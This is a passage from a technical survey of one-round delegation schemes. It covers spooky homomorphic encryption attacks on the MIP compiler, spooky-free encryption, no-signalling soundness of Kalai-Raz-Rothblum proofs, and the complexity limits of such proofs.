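Isolated provers lose this test with probability at least ε/6 on any graph of the second type. As before, each of them can be assumed to have a fixed table of colours. If the tables disagree at one or both ends of more than a fraction ε/2 of the edges, the verifier picks such an edge and sends a disputed vertex to both provers with probability more than ε/2 × 1/3 = ε/6. Otherwise, since the first table gives the same colour to both ends of at least a fraction ε of the edges, the two tables must agree at both ends of at least half of those edges. The verifier then picks one of these edges, sends its two ends to different provers and receives the same colour from both with probability at least ε/6.

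A single prover with spooky encryption can pass the verifier's test on any graph. It chooses f to be 1 if the two vertices differ and 0 otherwise, which a small circuit can compute by comparing their labels bit by bit. The evaluation gives encryptions of two bits that are equal exactly when the vertices are equal. The verifier expects two bits per colour, so the prover puts a fresh encryption of 0 in front of each bit. Every answer is then red or green, since the earlier example encodes red as 00 and green as 01.

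The two colours match when the verifier asks about the same vertex twice and differ when it asks about the ends of an edge. The prover does this without using blue or looking at the graph. It could convince the verifier that three colours are enough for a graph with a million vertices and an edge between every pair, which needs a million colours.

Repeating the test does not help, because the single prover can attack each pair of ciphertexts separately. It fails each repetition with only negligible probability, so it almost always passes all of them.

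This prover is an example of the gap in the soundness argument. If Alice and Bob each run it with 00 in place of the other's vertex, each still gets red or green with equal probability, but nothing ensures that their two colours are consistent.

### What the attack refutes

The compiler can turn a sound one-round MIP into an unsound argument, even when the FHE scheme is semantically secure. If LWE is hard, this happens when the compiler is applied to the colouring test with the LWE scheme. The attack also works against the 1998 PIR version, since a PIR scheme built from spooky homomorphic encryption has the same weakness.

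The attack leaves open whether particular combinations of MIP and encryption scheme are sound. Some MIPs may remain sound even if the provers can use any no-signalling strategy. Dodis and colleagues note that semantic security would suffice for such protocols, and credit Kalai, Raz and Rothblum with designing them. Many FHE schemes have neither a common random matrix nor a helpful program in the public key. The 2016 constructions do not give an attack on the compiler with such a scheme, but semantic security alone does not prove it sound either. Dwork and colleagues proved a similar negative result for a compiler that starts from many-round proofs with one prover.

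A verifier cannot assume that a good encryption scheme will lack this weakness, because the same property is useful elsewhere. Dodis and colleagues use it to let several parties compute a function f of their joint inputs in two rounds of messages. Each party broadcasts its encrypted input, and everyone evaluates f on the ciphertexts. Each party then decrypts the output ciphertext under its own key, and the XOR of the decrypted bits is the result. The same method can also split a function into pieces that reveal nothing about it unless all of them are put together. The outputs of the pieces on any input still combine to give the function's value.

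### A definition of encryption without spooky strategies

Dodis and colleagues also identified a property of the encryption, spooky-freeness, that would make the compiler sound for every MIP. Its definition compares two experiments. In both, an efficient procedure first draws messages m₁, …, mₙ and some side information.

- In the real experiment, each message is encrypted under its own key. The attacker receives all the ciphertexts and public keys and returns n ciphertexts, which decrypt to m₁′, …, mₙ′.
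- In the simulated experiment, there are no ciphertexts. A simulator produces each mᵢ′ from mᵢ alone, together with random bits that it uses for all n messages.

A scheme is spooky-free if for every efficient attacker there is an efficient simulator such that no efficient test can distinguish the two experiments. The test is given all the original messages, all the answers and the side information, so it can detect correlations between the answers, which semantic security does not cover.

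The simulator is a local strategy because each of its answers depends only on one message and shared randomness. In CHSH with random questions, it therefore satisfies y₁ XOR y₂ = x₁ AND x₂ with probability at most 3/4. An attacker on the LWE scheme satisfies this condition almost always. Anyone who sees the questions and answers can check whether the condition holds, so the LWE scheme is not spooky-free.

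We can now supply the step missing from the earlier argument and show that the compiler is sound. Let the messages be the MIP verifier's queries, the side information be whatever the verifier keeps for its final check, and the attacker be a dishonest prover. Isolated provers could give the simulator's answers, so if the statement is false, the MIP verifier accepts them with only negligible probability. The verifier's final check is efficient, so if it accepted the real answers noticeably more often, it would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two experiments.

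Spooky-freeness also implies semantic security when there are at least two keys. If an attacker could tell what the first ciphertext contains, it could encrypt its guess under the second public key and return that as the second answer, which would then depend on the first message. The simulator could not imitate this because it must produce the second answer without seeing the first message.

### Encryption that the prover cannot alter

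Cryptographers could build spooky-free schemes before anyone defined the term, because any non-malleable scheme is spooky-free and they already knew how to build a non-malleable scheme from any semantically secure one. In a non-malleable scheme, nobody can turn a ciphertext into an encryption of a related message. Dodis and colleagues need only a weak form of non-malleability. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and may then submit one different ciphertext and learn what it decrypts to. The attacker must still be unable to tell which of the two messages was encrypted.

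The simulator for such a scheme generates all n key pairs, encrypts zeros in place of the messages and runs the attacker on the result. If the attacker returns the i-th ciphertext unchanged, the simulator gives mᵢ as the i-th answer. Otherwise, it decrypts what the attacker returned in the i-th position.

To prove that this simulation is accurate, Dodis and colleagues replace the real messages with zeros one at a time. Semantic security could not justify this in the colouring test, because the attacker could not perform the decryption needed to compare the two answers. The non-malleability experiment allows the attacker exactly one such decryption, which is enough to obtain both answers and compare them. If a replacement noticeably changed the relation between the answers, this comparison would break the scheme.

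The compiler cannot use non-malleable encryption, because an honest prover must compute an encrypted answer from an encrypted question. Under such a scheme, the prover could only return the question or send an answer that does not depend on the question. In the colouring test, it would have to give every vertex the same colour. The compiler needs encryption that lets the prover compute on each ciphertext separately but prevents it from coordinating the results.

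### A construction that assumes the goal

Dodis and colleagues construct a scheme that is both homomorphic and spooky-free by requiring the prover to attach a proof to each answer showing how it computed that answer. The main tool is a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short, single-message proof of an NP statement. "Of knowledge" means that for any efficient prover that produces an acceptable proof, an efficient procedure called an extractor can recover a witness, the information that makes the statement true.

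Each original ciphertext in their scheme carries a proof that its creator knew the message inside, and the proof reveals nothing about that message. When the prover evaluates a function f on a ciphertext c to get c′, it attaches a SNARK showing that it knows f and a properly formed c such that evaluating f on c produces c′. Decryption rejects any ciphertext whose proof fails.

The half-ciphertexts of the LWE attack come from an evaluation on two keys at once, so the prover has no such account of them to offer. The security proof does not need to consider particular attacks, though. Whatever the prover returns, the extractor recovers the function that it applied under each key. The simulator can then apply these functions to the unencrypted messages, one function to each message. It no longer needs the secret keys to find out what the answers are. Semantic security therefore lets it run the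 prover on encryptions of zeros instead of the real messages. (A similar extractor handles the case where the prover returns a newly made ciphertext.)

Unfortunately, a SNARK already solves the problem the compiler was designed to solve. Someone who can produce a short proof of any NP statement can prove directly that the computation was correct, without encrypted queries or an MIP. Gentry and Wichs also showed in 2011 that no black-box reduction can base SNARKs on a falsifiable assumption. A black-box reduction uses the cheating prover only through its inputs and outputs. An assumption is falsifiable if there is an efficient way to check whether someone has broken it, as there is for LWE.

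Dodis and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and concede that it adds nothing for delegating computation, but it shows that an encryption scheme can be both homomorphic and spooky-free. They left open whether falsifiable assumptions suffice to build such a scheme. *Succinct Spooky Free Compilers Are Not Black Box Sound* (Brakerski, Kalai and Perlman, 2017) gives a negative result on this question for black-box proofs of succinct constructions.

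## Proofs that stay sound against no-signalling provers

Kalai, Raz and Rothblum found a different way to make the one-round compiler sound in *Delegation for Bounded Space* (2013), three years before Dodis and colleagues defined spooky-free encryption. They showed that the compiled protocol is sound with ordinary homomorphic encryption if the MIP rejects false statements even when its provers follow a no-signalling strategy. Their 2014 paper *How to Delegate Computations* (journal version 2022) constructed such an MIP for every deterministic computation.

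Most known MIPs are not sound against no-signalling provers. Kalai and colleagues observe that the provers can often choose at random among the answers the verifier would accept, which is a no-signalling strategy, as in the colouring test. The repair therefore needs both a short reduction from cheating provers to no-signalling strategies and a long soundness proof of a new kind for MIPs.

### From a cheating prover to a no-signalling strategy

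Suppose an efficient prover P* convinces the compiled protocol's verifier of a false statement with probability ε. Then P* yields a strategy for the original MIP. Given any queries q₁, …, qₖ, the strategy encrypts each one under a fresh key, as the compiled verifier would, runs P* on the ciphertexts, and outputs the k decrypted answers.

Isolated provers could not carry out this procedure, because it handles all the queries together. But the definition of a no-signalling strategy restricts only the distribution of the answers, not how they are computed. When the queries come from the MIP verifier, the procedure reproduces a run of the compiled protocol exactly, so the MIP verifier accepts the false statement with the same probability ε.

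The last step is to check that the strategy is no-signalling. Suppose two lists of queries, q and q′, agree for a group S of provers and differ elsewhere. If an efficient test could tell from the answers of S which list P* had received, an attacker could use it to break the encryption, as described earlier for two provers. The attacker receives the ciphertexts for the provers outside S, generates its own keys for the provers in S, runs P* and applies the test to the answers from S, which it can decrypt.

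Semantic security covers a single ciphertext, but q and q′ may differ in many places, so the usual proof changes the queries one at a time, going from q to q′ in at most k steps. If the whole change lowers the test's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, at least one step lowers it by 20/k points or more. For that step, the attacker needs only one ciphertext from outside and can produce the rest itself. Since k is at most polynomial in the security parameter, an advantage of this size still contradicts semantic security.

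The earlier attempt to prove the compiler sound failed because the attacker would have had to compare an answer it could decrypt with one it could not. No-signalling requires no such comparison because it concerns only the answers of S, and the attacker holds all the keys for S.

With three or more provers, the definition has to cover groups of provers as well as single ones. Suppose the first answer is a random bit and the second is the same bit XORed with the third prover's query. Each answer alone is uniformly random, but the two together reveal the third query. The reduction excludes this strategy too, since an attacker who generates the first two keys can decrypt both answers and XOR them to recover the third query.

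### Keys that match the length of the answers

The attack requires an efficient test, so the reduction gives only computational no-signalling. Kalai and colleagues' soundness proof for their MIP requires the stronger condition of δ-no-signalling, in which the two distributions are within statistical distance δ, so even a test with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most δ.

They closed this gap by making the encryption strong enough to resist an attacker who runs the best possible test. If the answers from S have ℓ bits in total, they can take at most 2^ℓ values, and the best test accepts exactly the values that are more likely for q than for q′. An attacker can store these values in a table with at most 2^ℓ entries and look up the decrypted answers. If the encryption withstands attackers somewhat larger than 2^ℓ, the two distributions must be statistically close.

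This requires sub-exponential security, meaning that for some constant c > 0, encryption with security parameter κ withstands attackers of size 2^(κ^c). The verifier then chooses κ so that κ^c exceeds ℓ. If c were 1/2, answers totalling 100 bits would need κ above 10,000. The keys grow only polynomially with the length of the answers, so they are short if the MIP's answers are short. When the total length is polylogarithmic, as in the 2014 construction, Kalai notes that it is enough for the encryption to withstand quasi-polynomial attackers, whose running time is 2 to the power of some polylogarithmic function.

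Dwork and colleagues are wary of such assumptions because they require one cryptographic problem to stay hard for an attacker with enough time to break another. They also note that the assumptions are not falsifiable in the usual sense. A later scheme avoids them by using an MIP that is sound even against computational no-signalling strategies.

### Removing the rounds from an interactive proof

Four years before the MIP result, Kalai and Raz's *Probabilistically Checkable Arguments* (2009) applied the same technique to single-prover interactive proofs. Their construction starts from a public-coin proof, in which every message from the verifier consists of fresh random bits. The verifier can choose all these messages in advance, but if it sent them unencrypted, the prover would see the later ones while answering the earlier ones. For every round i, the verifier therefore encrypts the first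 i messages together under the i-th key, and it sends all the ciphertexts at once. The prover computes its i-th reply from the i-th ciphertext.

They described the method with PIR. For each round, the prover writes out a database of its replies to every possible sequence of messages, and the verifier retrieves one entry. If a reply depends on λ bits from the verifier, the database has 2^λ entries, so the prover is efficient only when λ is about log n.

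For a proof with ℓ bits of communication, the security parameter t can be any number that is at least ℓ and at least log n. The resulting argument has length polynomial in t and is sound against cheating provers of size 2^t, with an exponentially small loss in completeness and soundness. Applying the transformation to the classical proofs for PSPACE gives one-round arguments of polynomial length. The honest prover in these arguments runs in time polynomial in 2^ℓ, so soundness against only polynomial-time cheaters would be a weak guarantee. Choosing t = ℓ³ makes the argument sound against provers far more powerful than the honest one.

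Kalai and colleagues later found a simpler way to see why this works. They treat each round as a separate prover, so prover i receives the first i messages. The result is an MIP, and it is sound against no-signalling strategies because a single prover could imitate any such strategy in the original interactive proof. In round i, this prover knows the first i messages and its own earlier answers. It draws its next answer from the distribution of prover i's answer, conditional on the answers already given. This distribution is well defined because the joint answers of provers 1 to i do not depend on later messages. After the last round, the single prover's answers have the same joint distribution as those of the no-signalling provers, so it fools the verifier equally often. (For δ-no-signalling strategies, the match is only approximate.)

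Sampling the conditional answers may take an enormous amount of time, so the original protocol must be a proof, meaning that it is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Kilian's four-message protocol, which Aiello and colleagues had tried to compress, is only an argument.

The keys must again suit the protocol. Dwork and colleagues' counterexample, mentioned earlier, is a three-message interactive proof that becomes unsound when compiled. They conclude that anyone using the compiler must account for the proof's communication and running times.

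Kalai and Raz combined their method with an interactive proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for circuits of small depth. This gave a one-round delegation scheme, but the verifier's work grew with the circuit's depth. Depth is the number of gates on the circuit's longest path, and it measures how long a computation takes when everything that can run in parallel does. Algorithms built around long loops have large depth. Kalai and colleagues give linear programming and the perceptron as examples, which use an amount of memory only linear in the input. They needed a different kind of MIP to delegate these algorithms.

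### Carrying a value around the triangle

The triangle test from the beginning is not sound against no-signalling provers, because the coin-tossing strategy described earlier always passes. A modified version gives a small example of how a proof can stay sound against them. Suppose the verifier also knows that corner 1 is red. When it sends corner 1 to both provers, it accepts only if both answer red.

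Assume that some no-signalling strategy still passes every time. When Alice and Bob both receive corner 1, both must answer red. By no-signalling, each of them then answers red to corner 1 whatever the other receives. When Alice receives corner 1 and Bob receives corner 2, Bob must answer blue, so he always answers blue to corner 2. When Alice receives corner 3 and Bob receives corner 2, Alice must answer red, so she always answers red to corner 3. But then both answer red when Alice receives corner 3 and Bob receives corner 1, and they lose.

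Each step of this argument uses only two answers. No-signalling connects the steps, because a corner keeps its colour when the verifier replaces the other question. The argument also requires every colour to be determined in advance. Once corner 1 is red, corner 2 can only be blue and corner 3 can only be red. If corner 1 could have either colour, the argument would have no fixed value to carry forward, and the coin-tossing strategy would work again.

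If every check may fail with probability ε, the errors add up. Alice's answer to corner 1 is wrong with probability at most ε, Bob's answer to corner 2 with probability at most 2ε, and Alice's answer to corner 3 with probability at most 3ε.

A deterministic computation has the same structure as the triangle with one fixed corner, because the verifier has the input and each later value follows from earlier ones. The difficulty is ensuring that the values stay correct over perhaps a trillion steps while asking only a few questions and keeping the errors from growing too large.

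### Encoding a computation by polynomials

If a program runs for t steps and uses s cells of memory, its history fills a table with one row for each step, and every entry depends on a few entries in the row above. Kalai and colleagues write this computation as a circuit with about s gates in each layer and N gates in total, where N is proportional to t·s. The proof is about the values on the N wires when the circuit runs on the given input.

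The provers encode these values as a polynomial, so that a mistake on one wire affects most of the encoding. Let H be the set of whole numbers from 0 to log N − 1, and let m = log N / log log N. There are N lists of m numbers from H, one for each wire. The low-degree extension X is the only polynomial in m variables over a finite field F that has degree less than log N in every variable and equals each wire's value at that wire's list. The size of F is polylogarithmic in N.

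For a circuit with N = 65,536 wires, log N is 16 and m is 4. Each wire corresponds to four integers from 0 to 15, and X has total degree at most 60. If F is the integers modulo 257, the table of X has about 4.4 billion entries. Two different polynomials of this degree agree on at most 60/257 of all points, so changing one wire changes more than three-quarters of the table.

The rules of the computation also become an equation. A list of short clauses can express that every gate works correctly, that the input wires carry the input and that the output wire carries 1. Each clause names three wires i₁, i₂, i₃ and three bits b₁, b₂, b₃, and requires at least one of the wires to carry its bit. Let φ equal 1 when a clause is on the list and 0 when it is not, and extend φ to a low-degree polynomial as well. Now define

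P₀ = φ · (X(i₁) − b₁) · (X(i₂) − b₂) · (X(i₃) − b₃).

For a clause on the list, the product is 0 exactly when the clause holds. The wires therefore satisfy all the rules if and only if P₀ is 0 at every point whose coordinates all come from H. The example has 15 coordinates and 2⁶⁰ such points, far too many to check.

The provers reduce this to a single claim by folding P₀ one coordinate at a time. To fold a coordinate, they use the polynomial's values at the points of H as the coefficients of a new polynomial in that coordinate. A polynomial of low degree is 0 everywhere only if all its coefficients are 0. After the provers have folded every coordinate, the last polynomial is 0 everywhere if and only if P₀ was 0 on all the points to be checked.

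The verifier tests at random places that X and the folded polynomials have low degree along random lines, that each folding step is correct along a line, and that P₀ agrees with X and φ. It repeats every test k times and sends each query to a random unused prover. The verifier cannot compute φ quickly by itself, but the part of φ that depends on the circuit can be computed in logarithmic memory, so the provers can supply that part and prove it correct with a simpler MIP for low-memory computations.

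### What remains when the provers have no tables

These tests closely resemble older ones, but the soundness proof is new. An ordinary soundness proof starts by treating each prover as a fixed table of answers, as the analysis of the colouring test does. If the tables pass the low-degree tests, they must be close to some low-degree polynomial, which encodes one set of wire values. A no-signalling prover has no such table, because it may call the same vertex red in one run and green in the next, depending on what the verifier asks the other provers.

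Kalai and colleagues first deal with strategies that rarely succeed. Suppose a strategy fools the verifier once in a thousand attempts. 2k copies of a test are asked together and split at random, half to the real verifier and half to a lenient one that accepts if fewer than r of its copies fail. If r or more of the 2k copies fail, the probability that the real verifier receives none of the failed copies is at most 2^(−r). If fewer than r fail, the lenient verifier accepts. Among the runs in which the real verifier accepts, the lenient verifier therefore rejects with probability at most 1,000 · 2^(−r), apart from a factor for the number of different tests. For r = 40, 1,000 · 2^(−r) is about one in a billion. Keeping only the runs in which the real verifier accepts gives a strategy that almost always passes the lenient tests.

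They then establish a local form of agreement in place of a global polynomial. If one draws k random lines through any point and asks for the values of X along all of them, each line gives a value at that point by interpolation, and most of the lines give the same one. Another set of lines may give a different common value, so these values still do not define a function. But they are reliable enough to run the folding argument backwards, from the last polynomial to P₀. Therefore, whenever one reads the wires around a single gate in this way, the values obey that gate's rule.

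This does not yet guarantee that the output is correct. The coin-tossing strategy for the triangle also satisfies every edge the verifier checks, although no colouring of the whole triangle exists.

### From one layer to the next

Carrying correctness forward gate by gate, as in the triangle, gives a useless error bound for deep circuits. Most gates have two inputs, and the output can be wrong if either input is. So if the values in one layer are each wrong with probability p, the bound for the next layer is about 2p. After 40 layers, the bound has grown by a factor of a trillion.

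Kalai and colleagues avoid the doubling by treating a whole layer as one object. Let p be the probability that the answers for a layer contain any error. When the provers are asked for this layer and the next one together, no-signalling keeps the probability of an error in the first layer at most about p. If the first layer has no errors and every gate between the layers obeys its rule, the next layer is correct. The probability of an error therefore grows with each layer by at most about η, the probability that some gate breaks its rule. After t layers it is at most about t·η, which stays small because the earlier steps make η much smaller than 1/t.

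The argument extends to the output layer with little loss of probability. If the statement is false, the correct output is 0, but the verifier accepts only when the output is 1, so no such strategy can exist.

The verifier never asks for two whole layers. The number of meaningful queries is only a fixed power of k and log N, and the remaining provers receive dummy queries whose answers the verifier ignores. The strategy must still be no-signalling on groups large enough to hold two layers, so the MIP needs enough provers to form such a group, and that number is proportional to the amount of memory, s. In the compiled protocol, the prover cannot distinguish an encrypted dummy from an encrypted wire, so it cannot exploit what the verifier leaves out.

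The 2014 construction removed this drawback by using a few points to represent each layer. Each layer receives its own low-degree extension, and the circuit gains extra gates that compute it. The extensions of two different layers differ at most of their points, so if k random points of an extension are all correct, the rest is very unlikely to be wrong. The argument then shows at each step that k random points are correct, instead of all s wires. Each step needs only a group of polylogarithmic size, and the errors still add up instead of doubling.

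Both versions compare the provers' answers with the correct values, so those values must be fixed before anyone asks a question. In a deterministic computation, the program and the input determine the value on every wire. A computation that checks an NP statement also reads a witness, which the verifier does not know. There may be many valid witnesses or none, and the provers' answers may fit one possible fragment in this run and another in the next. The induction then has no starting point, just as in the triangle without a red corner.

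### The resulting delegation schemes

As Kalai states the 2014 result, any deterministic computation that takes t steps has an MIP that is sound against statistically no-signalling provers. On an input of length n, the verifier runs in time n·polylog(t), apart from a term polynomial in the security parameter and log t, and the honest provers run in time polynomial in t. With the one-round compiler and a sufficiently strong PIR or FHE scheme, this gives a one-round delegation scheme with the same efficiency. It was the first to cover all deterministic computations under standard cryptographic assumptions, if sub-exponential or quasi-polynomial hardness counts as standard.

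The three steps from 2009 to 2014 differ in which feature of the computation makes verification expensive. Here κ is the security parameter.

| Year | Proof before encryption | Computations covered | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Interactive proof for circuits of depth d | Time t and depth d | n·polylog(t) + poly(d, κ, log t) |
| 2013 | MIP with a number of provers roughly proportional to s | Time t and memory s | (n + poly(s, κ))·polylog(t) |
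| 2014 | MIP with polylog(t) provers | Any computation in time t | n·polylog(t) + poly(κ, log t) |

The verifier can use each set of keys only once, because the soundness proof does not cover a second use. Kalai and Raz credit Rafael Pass with observing that a prover could send a specially prepared answer, watch whether the verifier accepts it, and learn something about the secret keys.

The MIP is also useful without encryption. A client with several servers that cannot communicate with each other could question them directly, and even shared entanglement would not help them cheat. Kalai and colleagues add that this guarantee would hold even if quantum mechanics were superseded, since it relies only on the principle that separated parties cannot signal to each other.

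### The exact power of these proofs

An MIP that resists more kinds of cheating can prove fewer statements. MIPs cover all of NEXP against local provers, but against no-signalling provers they cannot go beyond EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. This is because finding the best no-signalling strategy means solving a linear programme, that is, maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

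In the CHSH game, the unknowns are the probabilities p(a, b | x, y) of answering a and b to the questions x and y. There are 16 of them, and the constraints are all linear:

- Every probability is at least 0, and the four for each question pair add up to 1.
- For each x and a, the sum p(a, 0 | x, y) + p(a, 1 | x, y) is the same for y = 0 and y = 1.
- For each y and b, the sum p(0, b | x, y) + p(1, b | x, y) is the same for x = 0 and x = 1.

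The quantity to maximize is a quarter of the sum of the eight unknowns for winning answers. Its maximum is 1, which the earlier table of random winning answers reaches.

For an MIP on an input of length n, the queries and answers have polynomially many bits, so the linear programme has exponentially many unknowns. Known algorithms solve linear programmes in time polynomial in their size, which is exponential in n here. The best local strategy is much harder to find, because a player with Q possible questions and A possible answers has A^Q possible tables, which is doubly exponential when Q is exponential. A nondeterministic machine can guess a table and check it in exponential time, which is why local provers lead to NEXP. Ito (2009), in *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers*, attributes the EXP bound to Daniel Preda and concludes that no-signalling proofs cannot cover NEXP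 unless EXP = NEXP.

The 2014 construction reaches this bound, using (log T)^c provers for a computation of T steps, where c is a constant. When T is exponential, the number of provers is polynomial, so MIPs with polynomially many provers and no-signalling soundness decide exactly the languages in EXP.

With two provers, these proofs cover exactly PSPACE. Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto had shown that a two-prover protocol for PSPACE, which Cai, Condon and Lipton designed for local provers, is also sound against no-signalling ones. Ito proved that two no-signalling provers cannot go beyond PSPACE. His proof uses Borodin's theorem that any problem a parallel computer solves in time τ can be solved on an ordinary computer with memory polynomial in τ, so it is enough to approximate the exponentially large linear programme in polynomial parallel time. Nobody knows how to do this for all linear programmes,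 but Young had found a fast parallel algorithm for those with only non-negative coefficients.

To bring the game into this form, Ito lets the players sometimes refuse to answer. Alice's probability of giving an answer may fall below a fixed limit that depends only on her question, and likewise for Bob. This changes the equations into inequalities without raising the value of the game. For any question pair, the probability missing from Alice's answers equals the probability missing from Bob's, so drawing the two missing answers independently fills both gaps exactly. With three players, the added answers would also have to match the required distribution for every pair of players, and Ito could not extend the argument.

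For numbers of provers in between, *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (Holden and Kalai, 2019) gives the best result. It shows that a strategy with refusals for k players that wins with probability at least 1 − 2^(−ck²) can be turned into a true no-signalling strategy that wins with probability at least 2^(−dk²), where c and d are constants. The second probability is much lower, but it is enough when the MIP accepts true statements almost always and false ones with negligible probability. Deciding which case holds then takes memory polynomial in n and 2^(k²). If k is √log n, which is 4 for an input of 65,536 bits, then 2^(k²) equals n and the problem stays in PSPACE.

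Holden and Kalai's theorem covers only proofs with negligible error, so it does not exclude a three-prover proof for all of EXP that accepts true statements two-thirds of the time and false ones one-third of the time. Repeating such a proof with fresh queries would normally shrink the error, but Holmgren and Yang found that parallel repetition does not always help against no-signalling strategies when there are more than two provers. Adding provers could still shrink the error, but the proof would then have too many provers for the theorem to apply.

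Very long queries might also allow a small number of provers. Holden and Kalai cite a construction by Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar for EXP with a constant number of provers and queries of exponential length. Jahanara, Koroth and Shinkar (2020), in *Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality*, analysed a similar exponentially long proof. Assuming an unproved geometric hypothesis, they showed soundness with constant locality, meaning that the strategy need be no-signalling only on groups of constant size. The constants in the two results probably measure different things, since a verifier may ask a constant number of meaningful queries while the soundness proof relies on larger groups, as in the layer-by-layer argument. Neither construction would help a client who wants short messages.

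### The consequence for NP

The same linear programme explains why this method does not delegate NP computations. In a two-prover colouring test on a graph with v vertices, there are v² pairs of questions and nine pairs of answers to each, so the linear programme has 9v² unknowns. For a thousand vertices, that is a manageable nine million, while there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible colourings. If a test of this size were sound against no-signalling provers, anyone could decide in polynomial time whether a graph is 3-colourable by solving the linear programme. Since 3-colouring is NP-complete, P would equal NP.

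A similar limit applies to tests with longer messages. If an MIP for an NP-complete problem had polylogarithmic communication and no-signalling soundness, its linear programme would have quasi-polynomial size, and every problem in NP could be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which hardly anyone expects. Kalai and colleagues report that Dwork, Langberg and their co-authors had already considered MIPs with no-signalling soundness in their unpublished manuscript, but were looking for short arguments for NP and saw that such MIPs could not provide them. The advance of 2013 came from asking whether they could provide short arguments for deterministic computations.

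The linear programme limits only soundness proofs that treat the cheating prover as an arbitrary no-signalling strategy. A proof for NP could still rely on a property of the encryption beyond semantic security, such as spooky-freeness.

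## Later delegation schemes and why NP remains out of reach

Kalai, Raz and Rothblum's 2014 scheme covers every deterministic computation, but its security proof assumes encryption that withstands attackers with more than polynomial time. The prover must also fix its statement before it sees the encrypted queries, and only the holder of the secret keys can check the result. Later schemes removed these restrictions one by one. None of them gives short arguments for all of NP from ordinary assumptions, and a 2011 theorem partly explains why.

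### Ordinary hardness for parallel computations

Dwork and colleagues revisited the compiler of Kalai and Raz, which removes the rounds from a public-coin interactive proof by encrypting the verifier's first i messages under the i-th key. The original security proof allows the attacker time exponential in the length of the conversation. Dwork and colleagues found that this exponential time comes from a single step, in which the reduction must complete a half-finished conversation as well as any prover could.

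Suppose the original proof has k rounds, and in each the verifier sends one random bit and the prover replies with one bit. Suppose also that a cheating prover convinces the compiled verifier of a false statement with probability ε. We run the cheating prover on the ciphertexts, decrypt its first i replies and discard the rest. From round i + 1 on, the verifier sends fresh random bits and an optimal prover replies. Let pᵢ be the probability that the verifier accepts.

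When i is 0, none of the replies come from the cheating prover, so p₀ is at most the soundness error s of the original proof. When i is k, all the replies come from the cheating prover, so pₖ is ε. Some round j must therefore raise the probability by at least (ε − s)/k. For a cheater who succeeds half the time in a proof of 100 rounds, that increase is about half a percentage point.

An attacker can use this jump to break the encryption. It must tell whether a bit it receives is the one the verifier encrypted in round j or a fresh random bit. It has the secret keys for the rounds before j, so it can decrypt the cheating prover's earlier replies, add the bit it was given and complete the conversation with the best replies. If the bit is fresh, the verifier accepts with probability exactly pⱼ₋₁. If the bit is the encrypted one, the probability is at least pⱼ, because the best reply in round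 j is at least as good as the cheating prover's. Only the ciphertexts for round j and later contain the verifier's bit, and the attacker has none of their keys, so semantic security rules out a noticeable difference between the two probabilities.

All this works only if the attacker can find the best replies efficiently, which it can when the verifier has public coins and a memory of logarithmic size. A memory of 20 bits has about a million states, and in the last round each of them either accepts or rejects. The attacker works backwards from there. Suppose that from some state the coin 0 leads to states with acceptance probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the prover's reply, and the coin 1 leads to 0.5 and 0.1. The best replies give 0.6 and 0.5, so the state's acceptance probability is their average, 0.55. One pass over the million states for each round finds the best reply to each coin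 in every state.

The interactive proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which Kalai and Raz had compiled, already has such a verifier. Dwork and colleagues can therefore use any PIR scheme that withstands polynomial-time attackers to build two-message arguments for circuits of depth D, with communication polynomial in D and the security parameter. These arguments are short for every problem in NC, the class solvable by circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. They were the first nontrivial succinct two-message arguments to assume only polynomial hardness.

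One use that Dwork and colleagues suggest is proving that a search failed. A server that finds a solution among a trillion candidates can show it, but a server that finds none needs another way to prove that no candidate works. All the candidates can be checked in parallel and the results combined with about 40 layers of gates, so the circuit is only slightly deeper than the one for checking a single candidate. A short argument can then establish that the search failed. Their example is a Bitcoin mining pool that pays its members for unsuccessful searches, though they prefer to treat it as an illustration.

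### A sound proof that the compiler breaks

Dwork and colleagues' three-message counterexample shows that the limit on the verifier's memory is needed for security, not just convenient for the security proof. In this protocol every statement counts as false, so the verifier should always reject.

1. The prover picks a string of n bits, encrypts it under a public key of its own, and sends the key and the ciphertext.
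2. The verifier sends a random string of n bits.
3. The prover reveals a secret key. The verifier decrypts the ciphertext with it and accepts if the result is the verifier's own string.

Each secret key decrypts the ciphertext to only one string, so if secret keys have 1,000 bits, even a prover with unlimited computing power can open its ciphertext to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. If the verifier's random string has n = 1,100 bits, it is one of them with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

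In the compiled protocol, the verifier sends its string encrypted under its second-round key before the prover has sent anything. In its first message, the prover can present that key and ciphertext as its own, which commits it to the verifier's string without being able to read it. Its last message should then be the matching secret key, encrypted under the second-round key. Known FHE schemes publish this encrypted secret key as part of the public key, because the evaluation procedure uses it to remove accumulated errors. The prover copies it into its answer, and the verifier accepts every time.

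A verifier with logarithmic memory could not run this protocol, because it would have to remember the prover's key and ciphertext until the end. The larger security parameter used by Kalai and Raz also blocks the attack, because it makes the verifier's key too long to fit in the prover's first message.

### All of P, with the statement chosen last

In 2017, Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai extended delegation under ordinary hardness assumptions to all of P. They built a proof that stays sound against computational no-signalling strategies. Ordinary semantic security already limits a cheating prover to these strategies, so the verifier no longer needs keys that withstand super-polynomial attackers.

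The layer-by-layer argument of 2014 works because the computation is deterministic. It relies on repeatedly checking whether the provers' answers about a layer are correct. For a polynomial-time computation, anyone can do this by running the program and comparing the values. Because the check is efficient, its result cannot change noticeably when the verifier replaces the queries about other layers.

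The same scheme remains sound even if the prover chooses its statement after seeing the queries, a property called adaptive soundness. Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues explain in *Non-Interactive Delegation for Low-Space Non-Deterministic Computation* (2018) that the earlier schemes were sound only if the prover settled on a computation before the verifier drew its message. With adaptive soundness, a client can publish one set of encrypted queries, and any server can later attach a proof to whatever it has computed.

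The no-signalling condition must now also cover the statement, so that the statement and the answers of any group of provers together reveal nothing about the remaining queries. Semantic security ensures this too, because the prover sends its statement unencrypted and an attacker can include it in a test. The test may also depend on whether the statement is false. An attacker can check this for a computation in P by running the program, but no efficient way to check it is known for an NP statement.

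### What a prover learns from verdicts

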